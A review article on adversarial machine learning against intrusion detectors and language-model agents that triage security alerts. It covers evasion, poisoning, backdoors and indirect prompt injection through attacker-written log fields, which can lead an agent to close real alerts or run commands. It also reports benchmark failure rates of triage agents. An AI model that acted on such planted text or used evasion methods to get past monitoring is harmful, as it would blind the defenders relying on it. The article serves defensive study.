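# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning intrusion detection and on security pipelines run by AI agents

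## How machine learning and language models are used in intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system is software that watches network traffic, or activity on computers, and raises alerts about possible attacks. The idea dates from about 1980. Specialists wrote many of the early detection rules by hand, and still write many today. Machine-learning models now do part of that work by learning from recorded activity to tell attacks from ordinary use. More recently, security teams have used language models to read alerts and logs, write summaries and sometimes carry out the response.

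Both kinds of model analyze data that outsiders partly control. An attacker produces traffic that the detector examines and some of the text in the logs. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can exploit this and how defenders can respond.

### What detectors watch and how they decide

*Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes network-based from host-based systems. A network detector examines traffic on part of a network, most often at the boundary with the internet. A host detector runs on a single computer and monitors its logs, running programs, file changes and settings. One network detector can cover many machines, but it misses what happens inside them. NIST recommends that most organisations use both types.

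Detectors also differ in how they identify attacks. In signature detection, people write rules in advance that describe bad behaviour, such as "alert when one address causes many page errors in a row". This works well on known attacks and raises few false alarms, but it fails on attacks nobody has described yet, and the rules need constant updating. Broader rules can cover more attacks, but *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network rules in a working security team, found that rules matching a generalised characteristic significantly increased the analysts' workload.

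Anomaly detection systems instead build a model of normal activity and flag departures from it, so they can catch a new attack as long as it changes behaviour in some measurable way. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that this usually leads to a higher rate of false alarms, since plenty of unusual activity is harmless. An attacker might also gradually teach the system to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary, a problem Axelsson (2000) listed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

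To build a supervised classifier, engineers collect past examples of benign and malicious activity, label each one, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The algorithm produces the classification rule, and often nobody can read it. The model then classifies new activity, but it becomes outdated as the network and the attackers change. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) describes a simple remedy, which is to retrain the model periodically on recent data, some of which comes from outsiders.

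### One request, from sensor to alert

Suppose a stranger asks a company's public web server for a page that does not exist, as one of several hundred guesses at directories the company never meant to publish. Attackers probe like this before they break in, but broken links and harmless crawlers cause similar errors.

A sensor at the network boundary copies passing packets. On the server, the web software writes a log line with the time, the sender's address, the page requested, the browser name and the error code. Such records are telemetry, the general word for the logs, metrics and traces that systems record about their own activity. The web software supplies the time and the error code, but it copies the page and browser names from the request, and the sender chose those. A reader has to know the format of the line to tell which parts came from the sender, and every later stage of the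 pipeline relies on this record.

The next stage is feature extraction. Software groups the packets of one exchange into a "flow" and computes a feature vector, a list of numbers such as packet count and duration. The learned detector receives this list instead of the raw traffic, so it cannot use the name of a requested page unless someone designed a feature that reflects it. The company's own code computes the list, and an outsider normally cannot change it directly. But an outsider who sends the traffic can influence the numbers by choosing how many packets to send and how quickly.

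The detector turns the feature vector into a score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. The result also depends on training data from months earlier, which includes old traffic from the same network, labels from analysts or other tools, and perhaps a public dataset. Anyone who reads the alert is trusting both the vector and the training data, usually without seeing either.

### Why so many alerts are false

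Most alerts can be false even when the detector is good. On a network with 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious, a detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest will produce 99 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones each day.

- True alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

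The general form is Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of events that are malicious, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

P(attack | alert) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·a)

Because attacks are a tiny fraction of events, false alarms far outnumber true alerts. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% adds only one true alert a day. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its value removes 900 false alerts a day, and about half of the remaining alerts are then real.

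Axelsson made the same argument with different numbers, using the example of a small site that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, with two intrusions that each touch ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson also looked at research on operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people lose all faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false.

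Alerts also far outnumber reports of true attacks in counts from a working team. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 with 227 reports of true attacks from 2002 to 2022. The periods differ, so the two figures do not give a proper ratio, but no plausible correction would bring them close.

Someone still has to triage the alerts, which means deciding which are real and which need action first. If an analyst took five minutes over each of the 1,099 alerts in the example, triaging one day's alerts would take about 92 hours, or more than eleven people on eight-hour shifts, to find 99 real attacks. This workload explains the interest in automating triage.

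### From alert to response

The detector sends its alert about the stranger's request to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, the central store where a security team collects and searches logs and alerts. Servers and sensors send related records, including text the stranger wrote. Analysts in the security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools used to review alerts and respond to attacks, treat the SIEM as their record of what happened.

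In first-level triage, an analyst either closes an alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague. Closing an alert about a real attack is a worse mistake than escalating a harmless one, which only takes up the colleague's time, because a closed alert may get no further review and the attack can continue.

A language model can take over this step. The triage agent in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) filters alerts, adds what is known about the machine and the threat, ranks them, and returns "escalate" or "close" with a reason. *CORTEX* (2025) divides the investigation among several agents with separate roles. For the stranger's request, an agent might search the SIEM for other requests from the same address and check whether any succeeded. It would read the stranger's text as part of this work. Analysts rely on the agent's verdict, often without opening the log themselves.

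The language model sits behind a conventional detector partly because language models are slow. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) put the delay of existing language-model approaches at 3 to 5 seconds per alert, and judged this too slow for real-time use. At that rate, handling the example's 1,099 alerts one after another would take between 55 and 92 minutes, and handling the full million events would take at least 34 days.

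*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such agents triage alerts when nobody is trying to fool them. The researchers replayed four days of recorded company telemetry through a live SIEM and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. Each agent started from one alert and had to choose what else to look up. Five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all on the same underlying model, missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Often the agent ran a search, found no records, and closed the alert as if the empty result showed that there had been no attack. The researchers' own design, in which one agent challenges the proposed verdict and another judges the dispute, missed 3.1%.

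That last figure needs care because two web-server error rules accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts in this sample and for none of the benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and no others would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts. Nobody could have known that beforehand, but it means the test covers a narrow range of attacks. The failures of the five common approaches are probably the more informative result, because they happened on a set that looks easy in hindsight.

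The last stage is the response, which might mean blocking the source address, changing a firewall setting or taking the server offline. In an agentic security pipeline, a language model uses a chain of tools to investigate alerts and may run commands or change settings itself. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle for agents that run IT systems. An alert activates the agent, which queries the telemetry over several rounds and then submits a diagnosis and a proposed fix. Either a human engineer decides whether to apply the fix, or software applies it with no human involved. In both cases the decision depends on the telemetry, which Pasquini and colleagues observe that earlier work in this area assumed was trustworthy.

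### Where attacks enter

Evasion means changing malicious activity so that a trained detector labels it benign. The attacker alters the traffic or a program's behaviour at the start of the pipeline and leaves the model unchanged.

Poisoning means corrupting the data a detector learns from, or the notes, past cases and documents an agent looks up during triage. With a detector, the harm may surface weeks later, after the next retraining. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's reference work on terminology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when they targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

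A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned from poisoned data, that makes a model err when a chosen pattern appears. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests can miss the backdoor. The attacker usually needs access to the training data to plant the rule, and later to the live traffic to present the pattern.

Prompt injection through logs means planting text in a logged field so that a language model reading the log treats it as an instruction or as trusted evidence. The text arrives with a request, is stored in the SIEM, and takes effect at triage or response. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the underlying weakness to these models taking data and instructions through the same channel. They call the general case "indirect" prompt injection because the text comes from a third party rather than the model's user. The numerical detector may never process the text,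 so even a well-trained detector can let it through.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its design, parameters and training data, while a black-box attacker knows none of them. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know which features the detector uses but not its parameters. Researchers test against white-box attackers mainly to learn how bad the worst case could be.

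Researchers disagree about how realistic black-box attacks are. Vassilev and colleagues call them the most practical kind, since an attacker needs only an ordinary user's access to send inputs and adjust them based on the answers. elShehaby and Matrawy object that this does not apply to network detectors, whose answers go to the security team and not to the sender. The stranger in the example never learns whether the request raised an alert. Such an attacker can make changes without feedback, or practise on a substitute model trained on similar data and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the real detector.

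### Evasion stated formally

Let x be a malicious activity, such as the stranger's series of requests. Let F(x) be the feasible changes of x, meaning the altered versions the attacker could really produce. Let φ be feature extraction, so that φ(x) is the feature vector, and let f be the detector, which answers "benign" or "malicious". The attacker looks for a changed activity x′ such that

x′ ∈ F(x),  f(φ(x′)) = benign,  and x′ still carries out the attack.

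*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) divides these requirements into four. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the malicious function must survive it. A web request altered so heavily that the server rejects it, for example, fails the second requirement. The result must also look plausible to a person who inspects it and withstand any cleaning or filtering that happens before it reaches the model.

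The formula describes a problem-space attack, one that changes the real traffic, file or behaviour and must keep it working. A feature-space attack edits the feature vector directly, which an outsider normally cannot do. It looks for a set of edits δ such that

f(φ(x) + δ) = benign.

Editing the numbers in a dataset is far easier than altering the traffic itself, and many attack methods use the model's gradient to find the direction in which small changes lower the malicious score fastest. It is difficult to turn the edited numbers back into traffic.

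Suppose a flow has three packets of 100, 200 and 300 bytes, and the feature vector records the largest packet (300), the total (600) and the average (200). A feature-space attack might raise the first number to 700 without changing the others. No such traffic can exist, because one packet would be larger than all three together. If the attacker instead enlarges the third packet to 700 bytes, the total becomes 1,000 and the average 333. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features and write them as η. The detector therefore receives φ(x) + δ + η, where φ(x) is the original feature vector and δ is the intended change. The η term can raise or lower the detector's score, and the attacker usually cannot calculate it in advance.

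They also prove that a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints that real objects impose. The reverse does not hold in general, though it would if the attacker could set every feature independently to any permitted value. That is roughly true of the pixels in an image but false of packet sizes and their sum. So a proof that no feature-space attack exists would also rule out problem-space attacks on a detector, but finding a feature-space attack does not show that anyone could send the traffic.

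### The question that divides the field

By 2004 researchers had shown that small changes to a message could get spam past a learned filter, and in 2007 NIST warned that attackers often target intrusion detection systems. Yet Ennaji and colleagues found in 2024 that only a limited number of studies of learned network detectors include adversarial attacks in their threat models (their assumptions about what an attacker can do), which they regard as a gap that leaves a real threat unexamined. elShehaby and Matrawy accept that such attacks can compromise a detector, but argue that most published evasion attacks depend on conditions a real attacker could not meet. Language models complicate this dispute because an attacker may not need to know anything about the detector to plant text in a log.

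The practical disagreement is about whether a team should design from the start for attackers who tailor traffic, training data or log text to the detection system, or first build a system that can handle ordinary attacks and a thousand false alarms a day, and address those attackers later.

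## The case for designing against adversaries from the start

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) at the University of California, Berkeley, made the fullest early case for planning against such attackers. Their running example was a network intrusion detection system, and they asked whether a malicious party could send it events that would make it malfunction. They used "intrusion" for an attempt on the computers behind the detector and "attack" for an attempt on the detector's learning. Security teams already worried about intrusions, but the Berkeley group argued that a detector that learns gives outsiders another target.

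### Data chosen by an opponent

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the training of a classifier as a search for the rule f with the lowest total penalty:

f* = argmin over f of [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ]

The sum runs over the training examples, each an activity x with its correct label y. The loss ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and λρ(f) penalises complicated rules, which tend to fit chance patterns in the data. The formula covers only past examples. A rule that does well on them should do well next month if next month's activity comes from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of events in the same proportions. Many learning methods depend on this assumption, called stationarity.

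Retraining can cope with ordinary changes in a network. In intrusion detection, though, somebody on the other side decides what part of the data will look like, and gains when the detector errs. The 2010 paper treats this as a game. The defender picks a learning algorithm, H. Training data X come from a distribution P_T, and the algorithm turns them into a detector, f = H(X). The attacker, who may know a good deal about X and f, then uses some method A_E to choose the distribution of activity that the detector will face:

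P_E = A_E(X, f)

An attacker who can influence training can also influence P_T. Errors on P_E harm the defender, but a test set held out from the training data measures errors on P_T, and the two error rates can differ greatly.

Suppose a detector catches 99 of the 100 attack variants in its test set. An attacker who finds the missed variant can use it every time. The detector then catches none of this attacker's attempts, though its test score is still 99%. The earlier calculation of false alerts treated the 99% as a property of the detector, but when attackers adapt, the detection rate also depends on them.

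Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared security to chess, where a player has to anticipate the replies to a move before making it. A detector that withstands the attacks common at its release may fail once many sites install it, because attackers have little reason to study it before then. A good record in early use is therefore weak evidence that a detector will resist later attacks. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, had already argued that software can resist attack only if its designers and builders understand the specific ways someone might attack it.

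### Eight kinds of attack

To plan for attacks, a designer needs a list of them. Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the training data, so it is another name for poisoning. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for mistakes that the detector already makes. Evasion belongs here.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets an intrusion past the detector. An availability attack causes so many errors, usually false alarms, that the detector becomes unusable.
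- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular intrusion, person or service, while an indiscriminate attacker will settle for any of a broad class.

The choices are independent, which gives eight combinations. For an intrusion detector they look roughly like this:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the detector to permit one chosen intrusion | Train it to block one person or service |
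| Causative, indiscriminate | Train it to permit at least one intrusion, whichever that is | Train it to make so many errors that nobody can use it |
| Exploratory, targeted | Get one chosen intrusion past it | Trick it into blocking one legitimate machine |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Find any intrusion that it permits | Overload a slow part of the system |

The attacks in the availability column are easy to overlook. An attacker can defeat a detector by driving staff to switch it off with false alerts, and in the earlier example ten out of eleven alerts were false before anyone interfered. The attacker may not even want to break in. The 2010 paper mentions an unscrupulous merchant who wants a competitor's customers blocked as intruders.

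*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy violations to the scheme, in which an attacker uses a detector's outputs to infer confidential information from its training data. In this scheme, harm still starts with a classifier's output. Text in a log that leads an agent to close a real alert fits as an exploratory integrity attack, but text that gets the agent to run a command has no obvious place, because the command does the damage rather than a wrong label.

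### What evasion research had shown by 2006

The argument would be less persuasive if it were only theory. By 2006 researchers had evaded several detectors of quite different kinds.

Ptacek and Newsham studied signature-based systems, which did not use machine learning. A network monitor reads copies of packets and must infer how the receiving computer will handle them. The computer may discard a packet that the monitor counted or accept one that the monitor ignored, and an attacker can craft traffic to cause these mismatches. Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products with a known attack. All four detected it when it was sent undisguised, but a skilled attacker could evade every one of them.

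Some of these failures were simple bugs that Ptacek and Newsham thought vendors could easily fix and should have caught in testing. The disagreement between the monitor and the receiver was harder to fix, because the packets alone don't contain enough information to determine what the receiver did. Ptacek and Newsham thought the monitor would need a second source of information, and they called for a fundamental redesign. The bugs suggest that carefully testing a finished product can achieve a lot, so the missing information is the better argument for considering adversaries early.

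They also looked at automatic response. Several of the products could block an address that seemed to be attacking, so an outsider could get an important server cut off by forging attacks in its name. They advised operators not to let their systems react to arbitrary attacks. They were warning against acting on data that an attacker can write, nearly three decades before language models began to do the same job.

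Wagner and Soto studied pH, a detector that did learn. It ran on a single computer and recorded each program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. It learned which short runs of calls were normal and treated unfamiliar runs as suspicious. The researchers took a publicly available attack on a file server, checked that pH detected it, and wrote a program to search for a version that would produce only familiar runs. The first search found nothing. They then replaced part of what the original attack did with a different harmful action, and found a sequence that would have produced no unfamiliar runs.

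So the detector constrained the attacker, but not enough to prevent harm. Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against the learned profile but never ran it as a live attack, and they tested only one attack on one program with one detector. In their view, the results showed that a risk existed but not how large it was.

Later designers gave such detectors more information about each call, including the state of the program when it made the call. In *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005) accepted that this complicated the attacker's task but presented a way around the added checks.

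In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006) took a similar approach against PAYL, a network detector that learned how often each byte value occurs in normal packets and flagged packets with unusual frequencies. PAYL worked well on attacks that changed their appearance at random, since random bytes do not look like ordinary web traffic. Fogla and colleagues instead shaped a real attack so that its byte frequencies matched the normal profile. With its alarm threshold set to catch randomly disguised attacks, PAYL missed this one at every packet length they tried.

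Even with a threshold so strict that PAYL flagged 10% of normal packets, the researchers could evade it by spreading the attack over five medium-sized packets. On the example network with a million events a day, that false-alarm rate would mean about 100,000 false alerts daily. A more complex version of PAYL, which counted pairs of bytes, was only slightly better. The researchers thought that detectors that examine the structure of the content could catch these attacks but would need more computing power.

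These systems are old and simple by current standards, so their failure rates should not be assumed to hold for modern detectors. The way they failed is probably more lasting. PAYL and pH each measured a few properties of normal activity, and an attacker could reproduce those properties while still carrying out the attack. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, connect the early work on simpler algorithms with later attacks on deep learning, and find that misconceptions about how to evaluate security are still common. The Berkeley group extended the work to attacks on training data, and Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to 1% of its training messages.

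### Why not keep the detector secret?

Most of these attacks required the attacker to know how the detector worked, but Huang and colleagues argue that hiding it should not be the foundation of its security. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that security should not depend on unrealistic hopes of secrecy, because the protection is lost when the secret gets out. Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the whole design except for a key, which is easy to replace if it leaks. Replacing a leaked detector is much harder, since the team may have to choose new features and train a new model.

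Wagner and Soto argued that if many sites run the same detector, somebody will obtain the code. Hiding the learned profile may not help much either, because the same program on the same operating system behaves much the same everywhere, so an attacker can approximate one site's profile by studying other machines. Fogla and colleagues likewise assumed that an attacker could discover which detector a network used, perhaps from purchasing records, and called security by obscurity "a very weak position".

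Barreno and colleagues were less categorical in 2006. They assumed that everyone knows the learning algorithm, but they also listed "information hiding" as the main defence against exploratory attacks. An attacker who knows the algorithm and can see the detector's outputs might need only a few well-chosen probes to find its decision boundary, while one who knows nothing might need an enormous number. The paper left open how much secrecy helps. It also described a tradeoff in where to train. A detector trained on data from many organisations learns about new intrusions sooner, but anyone with a copy can test an intrusion against it before sending it. A detector trained at one site is harder to copy but has less to learn from.

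Huang and colleagues consider separately what an attacker might know about the algorithm, the features and the training data. A designer should assume that attackers know the algorithm. Features might stay secret, though many are standard and easy to guess. The training data are the most plausible to keep secret, but an attacker may be able to watch some of the same traffic. Huang and colleagues also caution that assuming an all-knowing attacker may be too pessimistic. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, assumed that the attacker had the exact training data, conceded that this was generally unrealistic, and defended it as a worst-case analysis. Such an analysis is little help in estimating how often attackers will make a system fail.

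Some secrets do work like cryptographic keys. Fogla and colleagues suggested that a detector could pick at random which pairs of bytes to compare, so that an attacker who knew the whole design would still have to guess the pairs. Their preliminary results were encouraging, but five years later Huang and colleagues knew of no strong guarantees from this sort of randomisation in security.

### Is attacking the detector the cheapest way in?

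The argument shows that attacking a detector is possible and can benefit an attacker, but not that it takes less effort than the alternatives. An intruder could disguise their traffic, but could also steal a password, find a machine that no sensor covers, or send an ordinary attack and hope that analysts with a thousand false alerts a day never reach the real one.

The game in the 2010 paper cannot settle this, because the attacker in it can only choose data and cannot, for example, steal a password. Barreno and colleagues consider a similar question, why exploratory availability attacks on learning components are uncommon. They suspect that for an attacker who wants to cause disruption and has no control over training, "other avenues of attack are more fruitful". The same could be true of evasion. The attacker in Fogla and colleagues' scenario already controls a machine on another network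 that communicates with the target, and may have easier options than reshaping byte frequencies.

Robust design can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. Barreno and colleagues accept that changes which protect an algorithm against the worst case will generally make it less effective on average. They discuss a spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues designed in 2004 to anticipate an attacker's best disguise. When senders disguised nothing, it misclassified some messages that the original filter got right. If a similar change raised the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 0.1% to 0.2%, analysts would face about 2,000 false alerts a day instead of 1,000, and the share of alerts that are real would fall from 9% to about 5%.

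The best reply is that attackers share tools. Once one expert has worked out an evasion and put it into a script, others can use it with almost no effort. Wagner and Soto had some evidence for this. The attack script they picked more or less at random already included a step for defeating a common protective measure, and the same code appeared in many other scripts. Whether evasions of learned detectors will spread this way depends on how similar the detectors are from one site to the next. If each network's detector learns a different profile, an evasion that works at one company may fail at another, and the attacker has to do the work again. Wagner and Soto expected profiles to be similar but did not measure this.

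They reported that their own evasion took a few hours once they had written the search program. They had the detector's source code and its database of normal behaviour, and they did not estimate how much effort an attacker without those would need.

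## The case for setting adversarial attacks aside at first

A security team can accept that attackers could fool its detector and still leave the problem for a later version. Sommer and Paxson made an influential argument for this approach in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why anomaly detectors based on machine learning were common in research but rare on working networks, and their answer had little to do with adversaries. Designers who postpone the problem usually give shorter and different reasons, which are covered below.

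### Detection is hard enough already

Sommer and Paxson compared intrusion detection with tasks at which machine learning had done well, such as recommending products. Learning algorithms are better at recognising things similar to their training examples than at finding something new, but an anomaly detector trained only on normal activity has to find new attacks. Errors are also far more serious in intrusion detection than in product recommendation, where a shop loses almost nothing by suggesting the wrong book.

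Network traffic varies so much, even when nobody is attacking, that normal traffic is hard to define. Detectors flag activity as unusual, but operators need to know whether it is harmful. Researchers also had few realistic public datasets to test on, partly because real traffic contains private information.

Sommer and Paxson considered evasion and agreed that adaptive opponents set intrusion detection apart from most other uses of machine learning. But exploiting a particular model takes time and expertise, and most attackers then were looking for any vulnerable site rather than a chosen victim. They therefore thought it sensible to start with the problems that detectors face every day. This reasoning is weaker for an organisation that attackers single out, and it would weaken for everyone if evasion became easy.

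More recent results suggest that the everyday problems remain. In *From Alerts to Intelligence*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran several host detectors on recordings of simulated attacks from a US defence research programme. Precision, the share of flagged items that belonged to an attack, was 32% for one detector, 0.6% for another and 0.4% for a third. The researchers had an interest in the comparison because it included their own system, SHIELD, which reached 98%. They also counted items as part of an attack only if they were named in the programme's attack reports, a stricter standard than most earlier work used. Still, the programme made the recordings in 2018, years before the detectors existed, so nobody had tailored the attacks to them.

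Language-model agents have basic problems of their own. In the triage tests that Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026, which all used GPT-4.1, the five common approaches wrongly closed attack alerts 602 times in total. In 211 of those cases, the agent had retrieved no records. Two of the approaches had the agent review its own verdict, but the reviews introduced more mistakes than they corrected. One corrected 16 and introduced 79, and the other corrected 25 and introduced 132. A team with an agent like this has good reason to fix its ordinary investigations before worrying about attackers who try to deceive the agent.

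However, the two problems overlap. An agent that treats an empty search as a sign of innocence will make the same mistake when an attacker has kept evidence out of the records, so fixing the ordinary fault also removes an opportunity for attackers. The fix may not be enough. The design by Tsegai and colleagues closes an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the search was sufficiently complete, but they did not test what happens when an outsider supplies the harmless explanation.

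### Obstacles to evading a network detector

elShehaby and Matrawy, in the March 2026 revision of their paper, make the most detailed case that evasion is impractical. They reviewed research on evading network detectors published from 2022 onwards and drew an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it underneath. The tree has two main branches:

- Change the feature vector directly. The attacker needs:
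  - access to the vector, which an outsider normally lacks;
  - knowledge of which features can be changed, either from an insider (very unlikely) or by guessing from commonly used features (uncertain);
  - up-to-date knowledge of the model, from an insider (doubtful), by querying it (very improbable) or from indirect signs such as response times (possible).
- Change the traffic. The attacker needs:
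  - access to the packets, which is much easier to get;
  - changes that leave the traffic valid and the attack harmful (uncertain);
  - a way to deal with side-effect features, the unplanned changes in other numbers;
  - a way to work back from the desired numbers to real packets, which requires the same knowledge of features and model as the first branch.

The first branch fails at its first condition. The second starts well and then runs into most of the same requirements.

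elShehaby and Matrawy also classify the obstacles, starting with what attackers know. An organisation that builds its own detector can keep the design private, and one that buys a product will configure it in its own way. Attackers who know nothing about the model still need some idea of which features it uses and how the software prepares them. Someone altering an image at least knows that the model receives pixels. Many papers describe an attack as black-box while giving the attacker the feature list, and elShehaby and Matrawy do not think those attacks deserve the name.

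Other papers assume that the attacker controls enough of the detection system to read its outputs. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that such an attacker could find a way to evade detection by trial and error, without gradients, and that by then the defender's problem would no longer be about machine learning.

A second group of obstacles concerns the features, few of which an attacker can exploit. Some are yes-or-no flags or protocol codes with few valid values. Others describe the server's replies, which the attacker does not control. Many depend on each other, so an attacker cannot, for example, make an exchange last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Features also differ in type and scale, which makes it harder to calculate a useful change.

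An attacker who changes real packets faces all of these obstacles and may also stop the attack from working. The receiving computer discards a packet whose header gives the wrong length, and editing the content of a database attack will probably make it harmless. Finally, the detector may change. If a team retrains it regularly, the attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date, and elShehaby and Matrawy report an experiment of their own that supports this.

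They found three published attacks that met their basic conditions, in which the attacker did not know the model, changed real traffic and kept the attack working. Each had a catch:

| Approach | Year | Main catch |
|---|---|---|
| Add random padding to packets, with no feedback | 2024 | It can make the traffic easier to detect |
| Infer the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times | 2025 | The signs vary with network load, and long observation risks discovery |
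| Practise on a substitute model | 2023 | It assumes access to half of the target's training data |

Despite the word "impractical" in their title, elShehaby and Matrawy still believe these three attacks could be lethal to a network detector.

The tree is a set of judgements without a probability or cost for any condition, and elShehaby and Matrawy offer no data on how often insiders leak information. Part of their case is that few papers check whether altered traffic still does harm. That gap leaves the attacks unproven but does not show that they fail. The review covers only the evasion of network detectors, so the obstacles it describes may not apply to poisoning or to text planted in logs.

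The claim that outsiders cannot see a detector's output also depends on what happens after an alert. If software automatically blocks an attacker's address, the attacker can notice that the connection has stopped working. This gives the attacker some feedback, though it is noisy because connections fail for many reasons. A pipeline that responds quickly gives more feedback.

elShehaby and Matrawy add that simpler attacks may work as well and more reliably, and they cite a slogan from earlier research, "Real attackers don't compute gradients." The stolen password mentioned earlier is one example. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, describe attackers who enter a cloud service with stolen credentials and then list and download files, as a developer would. They do not need to disguise anything, because the activity already looks normal. This is a strong reason to spend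 the first month's budget on account security. It is a weaker reason to ignore evasion for good, because the easy routes become less attractive as defenders close them.

### What hardening costs

Hardening can reduce speed as well as accuracy, and elShehaby and Matrawy group the drawbacks by where the defence is applied. Screening or randomising inputs adds delay and may hurt performance on legitimate traffic. Adversarial training, in which engineers add attack examples to the training data, takes much more computation and often lowers accuracy. Altering the model's outputs adds more work and can make results inconsistent. All three defences need skilled staff to maintain them. These drawbacks are plausible, but elShehaby and Matrawy do not quantify them.

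Agents are slow even without added defenses. *CORTEX* reports a median of 152 seconds per alert for its team of agents, against 45 seconds for a single agent with the same tools, though the team's false-positive rate was lower, at 14.2% rather than 24.9%. At 152 seconds per alert, one copy of the system would need about 46 hours to work through the 1,099 daily alerts in the earlier example. A security team could run several copies at once, but it would pay for each of them, and any additional security check would add to the bill.

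Some precautions take far fewer resources than adversarial training. A team can limit an agent to a short list of permitted actions without retraining anything. It can also choose features that outsiders find hard to change, a defence that elShehaby and Matrawy discuss. This is easiest to do while designing the detector. Pasquini and colleagues report that their telemetry filter did not affect their agents' normal performance. Limited resources are therefore a better reason to postpone adversarial training than to give a new agent broad permissions.

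### What six published designs assume

Six designs from 2023 to 2026 show what builders assume in practice. Two are host detectors that analyse records of system activity. *Kairos* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) turns these records into a provenance graph, a map of which programs, files and network connections affected each other, and looks for unusual links. SHIELD, by Sun and colleagues, uses a language model to investigate suspicious periods in the logs.

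The other four are agent designs. CORTEX triages alerts, as does AIDA, by Tsegai and colleagues. Manivannan and Alharthi's agent investigates anyone who accesses a decoy storage area that no legitimate user has reason to open. The agents in *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) can ask for a network connection to be blocked.

| Design | Log integrity | Clean training data | Attacks on the model |
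|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS (Cheng and colleagues) | Assume intact logs and a trustworthy operating system | Assume no attacker is present during initial training | Discuss evasion and poisoning, with a brief test of each |
| SHIELD (Sun and colleagues) | Assume nobody has tampered with the logs | Train on logs they take to be free of attacks | Assume attackers cannot compromise the language model, but test evasion through added log entries |
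| *CORTEX* | No stated assumption | No stated assumption | Names prompt injection as a weakness, with no test |
| Cloud decoy agent (Manivannan and Alharthi) | Trust the cloud provider to record events faithfully, but treat some fields as written by attackers | No stated assumption | Identify prompt injection, but the prototype lacks most of the defence |
| PocketAgents (Barbieri and colleagues) | Trust the source of the telemetry, but accept that attackers influence its content | No stated assumption | Do not trust the model's output, but leave prompt injection out of the tests |
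| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | No stated assumption | Use an existing model with no further training | No test, but recommend human review of high-impact decisions |

The two host detectors depend on the strongest assumptions about logs and training data, but they are the only two of the six systems whose designers tested an attack on the detector. None of the four agent designs includes a test with planted text.

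Other designers did plan for adversaries. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) presents CAPTAIN, a host detector tested against disguised activity and poisoned training data. It detects attacks with cautious rules and uses normal data only to reduce false alarms, so corrupted data has less influence. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that uses language-model agents. In March 2026, its designers used other researchers' attack code to add benign-looking activity to one dataset, and the detector's results remained stable.

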